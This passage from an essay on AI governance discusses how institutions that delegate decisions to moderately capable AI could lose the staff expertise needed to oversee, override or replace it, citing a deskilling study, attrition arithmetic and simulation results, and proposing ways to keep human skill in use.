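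After a scandal, officials may also replace the AI with a newer one that has a better reputation, instead of returning the decision to people. This may be the easiest reform to defend, since going back to human judgment would expose them to the criticism that led them to delegate in the first place.

### Whether people could take the decisions back

Delegating to a mediocre AI might seem to pose little danger to human control, because people can understand and replace it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) supports this view. It argues that democracies can delegate important decisions to central banks and regulators because legislatures can monitor these bodies, assess their performance and take the powers back, and that a very large gap in ability between AI and people would undermine all three. A mediocre AI is at most slightly more capable than people, so they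 should be able to supervise it.

They can do so only while they know how to do the work. In a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres or among the patients may have contributed, but it suggests even experienced people can lose skill within months.

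An institution can also lose skill because people leave. Suppose an agency has 100 caseworkers who can decide a claim without AI, 10% of them leave each year, and new staff learn only to operate the system. Fewer than half of the original caseworkers remain after seven years, and about ten remain after 22. The agency keeps its legal power to override the AI or switch it off, but that power becomes steadily harder to use. By then the agency may be using a much more capable AI, and the people who could have judged whether to trust it with more will have left. Early delegation to a mediocre system could therefore make later systems harder to control, even if the mediocre system never threatened anyone's control.

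Sahoo thinks that this kind of decline could become irreversible, because rebuilding expertise costs money that institutions will always prefer to spend on something more urgent. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from data about real institutions, and the model concerns AI that is far better than it must be for relying on it to be defensible. Institutions have rebuilt lost skills before, usually slowly and after a shock.

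Institutions can keep people trained if somebody is willing to pay for it. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that institutions which delegate to AI need trained people who can answer for what it does. It suggests they record where human judgment corrected the system and where their dependence on it has become too deep to explain in ordinary terms. An agency could also have its staff decide a random tenth of cases without AI. This would keep their skills in use and let superiors compare decisions made with and without AI, which they otherwise cannot do. But it would cost more than following the AI every time, and officials would have to explain why only some citizens' cases went to a person.
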